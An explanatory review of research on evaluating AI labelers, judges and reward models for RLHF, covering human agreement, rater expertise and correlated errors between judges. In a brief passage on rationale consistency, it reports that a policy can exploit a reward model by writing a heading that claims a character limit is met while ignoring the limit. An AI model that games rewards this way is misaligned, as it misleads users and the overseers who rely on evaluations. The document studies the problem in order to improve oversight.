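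The size of the labeler made a large difference to agreement. On summaries, the three sizes of PaLM 2 scored as follows:

| PaLM 2 labeler | Agreement with people | Kappa, if choices are balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 0.56 |
| Small | 73.8% | 0.48 |
| Extra-Small | 62.7% | 0.25 |

Yet people liked the policy trained on the Extra-Small labels almost as much. A reward model trained on those labels matched 66.4% of held-out human preferences, compared with 62.7% for the labels themselves. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of examples, but it fits the idea that random labeling errors partly cancel in training.

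### Whether higher agreement produces better policies

Lee and colleagues expected labels that agree more with people to train better policies. They tested this directly only once, by comparing policies trained on labels from two different prompts. Labels from a detailed prompt that also asked the labeler to reason first agreed with people 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for labels from a plain prompt that just asked which summary was better. The policy trained on the labels with higher agreement won 59% of the time.

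The reward models ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on the plain-prompt labels matched 77.9% of held-out human preferences, and the one trained on the detailed-prompt labels matched 74.2%. So although the detailed-prompt labels agreed more with people, the reward model trained on them agreed less, and people still preferred the policy trained with that reward model. With only two policies, this could be a coincidence. Lee and colleagues say the experiment is too limited to generalize from, and that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

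Reward model accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the trained model performs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors barely affect training and others even help it. Misranking two terrible summaries does no harm if the policy never writes anything like them. Overrating a stock closing line could do a lot of harm, because the policy can add that line to everything it writes. The researchers built versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do to training. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

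Another reason is that accuracy may stop mattering once it is high enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained against them. Reward models with very low scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and policy came from different base models or were trained on different ranges of prompts. Google started every policy and reward model from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which avoided a mismatch in base models and may help explain why its less accurate reward models worked so well.

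### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

A larger test needs many reward models, a policy trained with each one, and people to judge the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all the responses. For every prompt, each reward model's top-scoring response became the preferred answer and a randomly chosen one became the rejected answer. Direct preference optimization on these pairs produced nine policies, which differed only in the reward model used to train them.

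People then compared the policies in blind tests on LMArena, called Chatbot Arena at the time. Over six days in September 2024, the site collected 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models. On a scale like Elo, the best of the nine policies scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The original model scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that people could detect. Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. One with 7 billion parameters produced a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the policy trained with the largest, at 340 billion, came last.

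Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements of the reward models would have predicted these scores. They had two main sources of test data:

- **Human preferences.** These were 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models.
- **Correctness.** These were answers to mathematics, coding and other problems that a program can check.

The rate of agreement with individual human votes was the best predictor of the result. Measures of whether a reward model ranked the 20 models in the same overall order as people had almost no correlation with it. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) distinguishes between ranking whole systems and judging individual pairs, which helps explain this. A judge can make many mistakes on individual pairs and still rank systems well because the mistakes average out, but direct preference optimization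 learns from the individual pairs.

A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts predicted the votes better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, were negatively correlated with the votes. But the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a benchmark often predicts little among models that all do well on it.

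This is the best evidence that agreement matters, but it supports a fairly narrow claim. The strongest overall correlation was about 0.77, but with only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of measures, which makes the strongest correlation look somewhat better than it is. They used one base model and one training method, and they warn that the results may not hold for others.

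The test votes and the final votes also came from visitors to the same website. Agreement with Arena voters is therefore useful to a developer who wants to please them, because it predicted which models they would like. The correctness tests were weaker predictors, and Frick and colleagues explain that correctness and human preference don't always align. When they adjusted the final scores for the style of the answers, the human-preference measures became slightly less predictive while the correctness measures held steady, so part of what the agreement rate had predicted was apparently a shared taste in style.

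### The same choice for different reasons

Two judges can agree on a pair for different reasons. Lee and colleagues give an example where the AI labeler compared two summaries of a post about a long-distance relationship. It chose the clearer one, and one of its reasons was that the other summary wrongly said the girlfriend had graduated from college. That summary actually mentioned her "lack of college graduation". The pair still counts as full agreement if the human labeler also chose the clearer summary.

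Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how common this is. They worked at Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's AI team, and used the annotators' written reasons in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split each written explanation into separate, specific points, such as "response A exceeds the character limit". An AI judge then listed its own reasons for preferring one of the two responses, and another model matched the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons could match at most one human reason, so a single vague complaint couldn't earn credit several times. The resulting score is called rationale consistency:

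$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

$H_k$ is the number of human reasons for example $k$, and $S_k$ is the total score for the matches. A judge that finds three of four human reasons gets 0.75 for that example.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B because A left out the product name, used hashtags and broke the limit, but also noted that B had dropped a required phrase. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. The larger model, o3, identified three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini identified none. It favored B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that said the ads were under 100 characters, but it didn't check whether they were.

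Across the whole test, the two models agreed with human choices about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

An AI labeler that relies on a heading to judge whether an answer meets a character limit will pick the right answer as long as the heading is true. On the original pairs, its agreement rate would be the same as that of a labeler that counted the characters. Reinforcement learning can then produce a policy that writes the heading and ignores the limit.

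Training a judge only to match human choices seems to make the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They then trained a second judge to match both human choices and human reasons, multiplying the two scores to get the reward. Its rationale consistency reached 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

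They also used both judges to train policies. On an automated benchmark, the policy trained with the second judge scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% for the policy trained with the first. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The measure has limits. A judge's stated reasons may only justify a choice it made on other grounds. A judge also gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the human annotator missed. And because the researchers kept examples with up to seven human reasons but limited judges to a short list of reasons, such as five, even a perfect judge couldn't always score 1. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a model's reasoning is wrong. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is better evidence, because both models were scored under the same limits.

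### Whether human agreement is the right yardstick

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes this agreement as evidence of convergent validity, meaning that two measurements of the same thing give similar results. Agreement supports the judge's validity only if at least one of the two is known to measure the right thing. The paper argues that human ratings often don't meet this condition because researchers define their criteria vaguely and annotators interpret them differently.

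An AI labeler's agreement with people means more when people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls an AI judge human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average. The label is meaningful there because people agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, had people and models classify research questions, and its human raters had a kappa of only 0.17. Its AI judge agreed with the expert slightly better than another person did. That judge might well pass as human-like under the *Judge's Verdict* rule, but the label would mean little because the human raters barely agreed with each other.

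Human agreement can be low even when people rate carefully. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that many items have more than one correct rating, depending on how a reader interprets the instructions. For example, labelers split four to three between coverage and accuracy when comparing the two summaries of the wedding-dress post. Scoring an AI labeler against one person's choice on such a pair mostly measures whether the two made the same trade-off.

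An experiment by Gehrmann suggests that AI judges have not reached the limit that noisy human labels allow. The task was to decide whether an article supported a summary. Human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and general-purpose language models matched the human labels at about the same rate, between 70% and 74%. But a smaller model trained specifically on such labels had a clearly higher correlation with them. The human labels therefore contained a consistent pattern that the general-purpose models had missed, though that pattern could include the raters' habits as well as real differences in accuracy.

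Another response is to evaluate AI judges without comparing them to human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge is consistent with itself. The researchers reverse the order of two answers and count how often the verdict changes. They also check whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. When all the answers came from one capable model, so that their quality was similar, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 25% of pairs and people changed theirs on 33%. The researchers take this as a sign that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard.

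That comparison is unfair to people. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different annotators so that no one would remember their first answer. The human figure therefore includes ordinary disagreement between two people, while the Gemini figure compares one model with itself.

Consistency is also a weak requirement. A judge that contradicts itself has made at least some errors, but a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always picks the longer answer would pass both tests perfectly. Feng and colleagues found that the more consistent of their 13 models also made fewer errors on questions with known answers, so testing consistency helps screen out bad judges, though it can't replace a comparison with the target standard.

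The astronomy study proposes a next version that would use fewer labels, define each one by conditions a rater can check, and measure agreement among people before scoring any judge. Part of the summarization task could also use checkable conditions. Two careful readers can check whether a post gives its author's age, but they may never agree on whether a summary captures the post's essence.

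## How rater expertise changes the verdict

Researchers call people "experts" for any of three advantages: training and care in the rating task, knowledge of the subject, or the time and tools to verify claims. Any patient reader can check whether a Reddit post gives its author's age, but checking a summary of a drug trial also takes medical knowledge, and checking an answer full of citations takes time and a way to look them up. OpenAI's summary labelers had a lot of training in rating, but the Reddit posts called for no specialist knowledge. A cardiologist who spends two minutes on an answer has the knowledge but not the time. The target standard is the judgment of careful experts with enough time, which requires all three advantages, but most studies provide only one or two.

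### Answers with known errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how different judges react to errors they had planted. They took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, from an existing chatbot test set. They left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that ordinary readers could judge the answers.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote 12 kinds of answer to each question. Six were about 100 words long: a correct answer, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, and two with correct facts but spelling or grammar mistakes. The other six were the same types at about 50 words. Where GPT-4 left out an intended flaw, the researchers edited the answer by hand.

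Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors were obvious. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji paired every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, which produced 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 US crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk, each of whom judged about 14 pairs. Workers needed more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also judged the pairs. The 20 expert raters, who counted as experts because they held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged only 200 pairs, ten each, in about 20 minutes.

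The researchers turned each group's choices into Elo ratings. If two kinds of answer have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of the first against the second, counting a tie as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

| Kind of answer, from Wu and Aji | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
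| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Experts rated correct answers 270 points above equally long answers with major errors, which corresponds to an expected score of 83%. The gap was 621 points (97%) for GPT-4, 341 points (88%) for Claude-1, and only 66 points (59%) for crowdworkers. When the correct answer was half as long as the one with major errors, crowdworkers leaned toward the wrong answer, while the experts and both models still rated the correct one higher.

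The experts' ratings are less precise than the others because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, versus 880 for the crowdworkers. Ratings also start at 1000 and move a little after each comparison, so the experts' ratings had fewer chances to move apart, and their 270-point gap may well be an underestimate.

Subject knowledge probably explains little of the difference between experts and crowdworkers. Wu and Aji chose questions that the general public could judge, and two minutes per pair left little time for research. Most people who read the advice about ten cups of coffee would know it was bad. The experts most likely read more carefully or cared more about accuracy.

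The models also detected errors, but their ratings reflected different priorities from the experts'. Both models rated badly wrong answers in good English above correct answers in poor English, while the experts strongly preferred the correct answers. GPT-4 also rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. Its written explanations show that it sometimes chose a longer answer even after identifying major errors in it.

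On individual pairs, crowdworkers and experts agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08. Experts agreed only slightly more with the models, at 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude-1, and with only 200 pairs those differences could easily be noise. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other far more, at 0.51. Although experts and GPT-4 both separated correct answers from badly wrong ones on average, GPT-4's verdict on a given pair was almost no help in predicting an expert's. This is probably partly because people gave many ties and many pairs differed only slightly in quality.

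### Scoring accuracy separately

An evaluator who picks a badly wrong answer may have missed the errors, or noticed them but given more weight to something else. Wu and Aji's second experiment helps to tell these apart because they asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated an Elo rating for each.

In GPT-4's overall verdicts, long answers with several minor errors had beaten short correct answers by 110 points. When GPT-4 rated accuracy alone, the short correct answers led, 1158 to 993. It had evidently detected many of the errors but given them too little weight in its overall verdicts. The experts' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ratings, which suggests that they had already been judging mainly on accuracy.

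Crowdworkers did no better when asked specifically about accuracy, rating short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955. They seem to have missed the errors rather than forgiven them, since a direct question should have led them to penalize errors they had noticed. However, the test was a little harder for the crowdworkers, because they gave all three verdicts on one page, where an overall impression can influence each answer, while GPT-4 received three separate queries.

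Asking about accuracy separately can therefore help with evaluators who see errors but undervalue them. It does much less for evaluators who don't check.

### Newer models against crowdworkers

GPT-4 and Claude-1 are long out of date, and a master's degree is a loose standard for expertise. Two later studies used stronger models and people with more relevant expertise. In both studies, the models agreed with the more qualified people more closely than crowdworkers did.

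Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own rating questions, 21 in all. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three models answered these questions, which included whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice and whether the response would make the other person feel understood.

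Because the answers were on scales, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. If one judge picks point $i$ on a scale of $k$ points and another picks $j$, the credit is

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

On a five-point scale, judges who differ by one point get 15/16 of full credit, and judges at opposite ends get none. The calculation then corrects for chance, as ordinary kappa does.

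The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. Crowdworkers were less reliable than the models on all four datasets. Gemini also tended to agree with the experts most on the questions where the experts agreed most with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions. For crowdworkers the correlation was only 0.17, so the difficulty of the questions explains little of their disagreement with the experts.

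The figure of 0.60 doesn't mean that Gemini was better than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. They also compared crowdworkers with that median, so the comparison between crowdworkers and the model is fairer. It's also somewhat unclear what the experts' ratings represent, because several questions ask how a message would make its recipient feel, and the recipient would know that better than a communication expert.

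Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made a similar comparison on political texts. They repeated classification tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text is negative campaigning. Thirteen models, three human coders and 165 crowdworkers used the same written instructions. The coders were the researchers themselves, PhD students trained in political science. They did no practice rounds and didn't discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

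The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle more than two judges. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61. Twelve of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders, and the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored lower. On the other seven tasks, the coders averaged 0.28 with one another, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the models did on both sets of tasks.

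Models also tended to disagree with the coders on texts where the coders disagreed with each other. On the first seven tasks, the models matched a coder on about 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed, and on about 66% where the other two disagreed. A mismatch on a text where the other two disagreed may not be an error.

The coders had subject training and good reason to be careful, but no training in the particular tasks. Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably agree more, and that their results don't show how models compare with such a team. They also asked specialists to classify some texts on two topics, and found no systematic sign that the coders disagreed with the specialists, or with the original studies' annotators, more than with each other. For these tasks, careful reading may have mattered more than deep subject knowledge.

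GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped draft the instructions, which may have given the models a small advantage. But the main findings held when the researchers used detailed original instructions from three other papers.

Better instructions can also partly substitute for training. For the task of spotting references to an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

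### Checking a stronger judge with a weaker one

A developer who trains a policy on AI labels and tests it with crowdworkers may therefore be using the weaker judge to check the stronger one. The two recent studies make it unsafe to assume the human verdict is more reliable, though they don't prove it is less reliable in any particular pipeline, since rating a conversation or classifying a speech differs from choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

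Wu and Aji's ratings allow a rough estimate of how many judgments a test needs to detect a difference in factual accuracy. Suppose two policies are identical except that one makes several major factual errors in a tenth of its answers. If evaluators behaved like the 2023 judges, the accurate policy would score about 50.9% with crowdworkers, 53.3% with experts and 54.7% with GPT-4. By the standard sample-size formula for a proportion, a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would require about 30,000 judgments from crowdworkers, 2,500 from experts or 1,200 from GPT-4.

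Collecting more votes helps only if crowdworkers tend to prefer the better answer. Suppose the AI labels trained a policy to give short, correct answers to questions that a competing model answers at greater length but with major errors. Based on the 2023 ratings, crowdworkers would favor the competing model about 58% of the time on those questions. A larger sample would make the wrong result look more certain, and the developer might conclude that the labels were bad when the AI labeler was actually better than the crowdworkers at spotting errors.

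A win for the AI-trained policy is hard to interpret for the same reason. It suggests that training on the AI labels didn't produce behavior that crowdworkers noticed and strongly disliked. It is much weaker evidence about factual errors that only a more careful judge would catch. We can't tell how much this affects the Google experiment, since the evaluators' expertise is unknown.

### Experts who disagree

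Hiring expert evaluators solves this only if they apply roughly the same standard. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had developed from patents. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years' experience. The scores covered six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size.

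The researchers asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. Given no examples, it matched one expert's scores exactly 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. So whether a model agrees with "an expert" can depend greatly on which expert the researchers hired. Some of this spread may come from differences in how generously the experts score, which wouldn't matter if they were only choosing between two answers.

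The experts' explanations of their criteria did little to improve the model's predictions. When the researchers adjusted the model using an expert's professional background, adding that expert's stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. Experts may rely on knowledge that they can't easily put into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring, so some of the criteria may have been rationalizations.

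Individual experts weren't fully consistent over time either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same and the rest had moved by one point. All the percentages Lin and colleagues report for this test are multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

Experts agree well on some things. In the empathy study, weighted kappa between experts was 0.77 for whether a response gave practical advice, but 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the person's experiences. A rater can point to advice in the text, whereas judging understanding takes more interpretation. The business proposals showed a similar pattern. After adjustment, the model matched experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time and for innovativeness only 4% of the time. The case for expert evaluators is therefore strongest when they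 are asked about something they can find or check, which is one reason to use them to audit specific errors.

### Work where models trail specialists

Models have also done poorly on some tasks that require specialist knowledge. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that human experts had labelled by consensus. The models received the same guidelines as the experts. None of the four standard models averaged more than 69% accuracy, and the best result ranged from 47.5% on one legal dataset to 86.5% on another. The other two, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, were only slightly better.

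Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI in which none of six models met the group's standard for its own employees. That test measured how well the models did the work, and a model can be better or worse at judging work than at doing it.

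*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment directly by asking them to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

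To estimate how well people do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who hadn't been part of the same discussion. Those scores matched the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to the 50% that guessing would give. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell which models are better.

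The 77% applies only to pairs of proposals where at least one expert saw a clear difference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterward across all confidence levels. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion.

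Fable 5's errors also followed a pattern. Each proposal answered a particular research question, and the model got 69% right on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy of 60% therefore implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Researchers and models had the same scoring guide, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models tended to do so anyway. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. An AI labeler with this habit would consistently favor one kind of proposal, and a reward model trained on its labels would learn that preference.

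The researchers in this study knew the subject, but were scheduled to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE* that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't search the web. With a day per proposal, the researchers might have agreed more, and might have preferred different proposals.

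Models look better on a test with measurable results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Sherburn compared how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

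The two results can both be right, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which project is worth doing. The standards also differ, since *TasteVal* scores how well the experiments worked, while *TASTE* scores agreement with researchers who had read the proposals but hadn't carried them out. If a model disagrees with those researchers, *TASTE* can't show whether the model or the researchers would have picked the more successful project.

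## When a second judge adds little information

When an AI labeler and a person choose different answers, one of them is wrong, but they can also both choose the wrong answer. A developer who counts agreement as confirmation will miss these shared errors. The number of shared errors depends on how accurate the two judges are and whether they tend to be wrong on the same pairs.

This assumes that one output in every pair better meets the target standard. That is reasonable for questions like which of two summaries is more faithful to its source, but it is false when the choice is a trade-off, as with the two wedding-dress summaries.

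### Independent errors and different judges

Two judges' errors are *conditionally independent* if, given the right answer, knowing that one judge chose wrongly doesn't change the probability that the other did. The definition conditions on the right answer because two good judges' choices shouldn't be independent overall, since both tend to find the right answer and so will often agree.

A person and a language model can make correlated errors even though they are different kinds of judge. If both lean toward longer answers, they will get many of the same pairs wrong. Two people with the same training can still err independently if most of their mistakes are momentary lapses.

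Difficulty alone can also make two judges' errors coincide. Suppose half the pairs are easy and each judge gets 5% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and each judge gets 45% wrong. Within each half, the judges' errors are independent. Each judge is wrong on 25% of all pairs, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 6.25%. Both are actually wrong on 10.25%, because most of their errors fall in the hard half. A correlation between two judges' errors therefore doesn't prove that they share a bias, but it does mean the second judge catches fewer of the first one's errors than its accuracy suggests, in this case 59% instead of 75%.

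### Two ways to reach 78% agreement

Let $e_1$ be the labeler's error rate and $e_2$ the person's. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share $e_1e_2$ of pairs. The error covariance, $c$, is the difference between the actual share and that figure:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + c$$

At least one judge is wrong on $e_1 + e_2 - (e_1e_2 + c)$ of pairs, and both are right on the rest. With only two answers to choose from, judges who are both wrong have also chosen the same answer. The agreement rate is therefore the share where both are right plus the share where both are wrong:

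$$A = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2(e_1e_2 + c)$$

One agreement rate can't determine three unknowns. The table shows two situations that both produce 78% agreement, the rate at which PaLM 2 Large matched the human labels on summaries in the Google study.

| Per 1,000 pairs | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 87.4% | 75% |
| Error covariance, $c$ | 0 | 0.0775 |
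| Both right | 764 | 640 |
| Only the person right | 110 | 110 |
| Only the labeler right | 110 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 140 |
| Share of the labeler's errors that the person catches | 87% | 44% |

In the first case, the labeler makes 126 errors and the person gets 110 of those pairs right. In the second, the labeler makes 250 errors and the person again gets 110 of them right. Both cases have 220 disagreements, and each judge is right on half of them. The cases differ only in the 780 pairs where the judges agree. About 2% of those shared verdicts are wrong in the first case and 18% in the second, so telling the cases apart requires auditing pairs where the judges agree.

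Cohen's kappa doesn't help, because it takes no account of accuracy and is 0.56 in both cases if choices are balanced. *Error consistency*, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on, corrects for accuracy instead. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two independent judges of the same accuracy would reach:

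$$k = \frac{A - A_{\text{ind}}}{1 - A_{\text{ind}}}, \qquad A_{\text{ind}} = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + e_1e_2$$

It is 0 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. But calculating it requires the error rates, and measuring those requires a set of pairs with known right answers.

The same algebra gives the size of the distortion when researchers use one judge's imperfect choices as the answer key. The other judge's score is then the agreement rate, $A$, while its true accuracy is $1-e_2$ if we now let $e_2$ be the error rate of the judge under test and $e_1$ that of the judge supplying the key. The difference is

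$$A - (1-e_2) = 2(e_1e_2 + c) - e_1$$

The score is too high whenever the judge under test repeats more than half of the errors in the key. The labeler scores 78% in both cases, but it is right 87.4% of the time in the first and 75% of the time in the second.

Developers usually can't work out $c$ for their own pipeline, because the labeler and the final evaluators judge different material, as they did in the Google study.

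### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Medical statisticians faced the same problem with diagnostic tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly. With two tests, there are five unknowns: each test's rate of missed cases, each test's rate of false alarms, and the share of patients who have the disease. The results sort patients into four groups (both positive, both negative, and the two mixed results), whose shares must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers.

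*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) offers a solution to this problem. If researchers give both tests to two populations with different rates of disease, they have six facts and six unknowns, and can solve for all the error rates. The solution requires that the tests have the same error rates in both populations and that their errors are conditionally independent. *The Effect of Conditional Dependence on the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Vacek, 1985) shows that if the second condition fails because the tests tend to err on the same patients, the method makes both look more accurate than they are.

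When two judges agree 78% of the time, a researcher who assumed that they were equally accurate and erred independently would estimate that each was right 87.4% of the time, even if the true figure were 75%. The earlier estimate that OpenAI's labelers were right about 83% of the time relies on the same assumptions, so it is too high if the labelers shared some errors.

Hui and Walter's method also fits preference labels poorly because it needs two populations with different rates. If the order of the two answers is random, the first answer is better half the time in any set of pairs. The method suits yes-or-no questions better, such as whether a summary contains a fabricated detail.

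Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a widely used method for combining several observers' judgments. It estimates the right answers from the observers' choices, then estimates each observer's error rates from those answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, this kind of aggregation also assumes conditional independence. The method has no outside source of truth, so if most observers make the same error, it is likely to treat that error as the right answer and assign higher error rates to observers who disagree.

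Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study this danger in data annotation by people and AI together. In one of their examples, an annotator picks the longer of two answers, and reviewers, who may be people or models, check that preference label. Suppose the label has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, and reviewers approve 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If the reviewers judge independently, each approval multiplies the odds by four, so after two approvals the label's probability of being right appears to be 98.5%. But if the reviewers also lean toward longer answers, they would probably have approved the label whether or not it was right, and the true probability is still close to 80%. Yang and colleagues prove that a method that treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

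Their alternative considers both explanations, that the label is right and that a shared bias favors it, when deciding whether to request another review, a fresh label or a final ruling. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this lowered the combined penalty for errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The method is only guaranteed to choose the best action if the developer already knows how the bias affects reviewers, which is usually hard to determine.

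### Models repeat one another's errors

Most of the evidence on correlated errors concerns pairs of language models. It shows that judges from different companies can share a lot of errors, but it doesn't measure how many errors a person and a model share.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

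Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. Each judge scored models weaker than itself too high, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It scored stronger models too low, because it couldn't give credit for a right answer it had missed.

Goel and colleagues found a related problem with judges of free-text answers. All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

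They also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The better the models, the more similar their mistakes were, after adjusting for the agreement due to higher accuracy alone. If the trend continues, stronger models used as labeler and AI evaluator will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be ones that both make.

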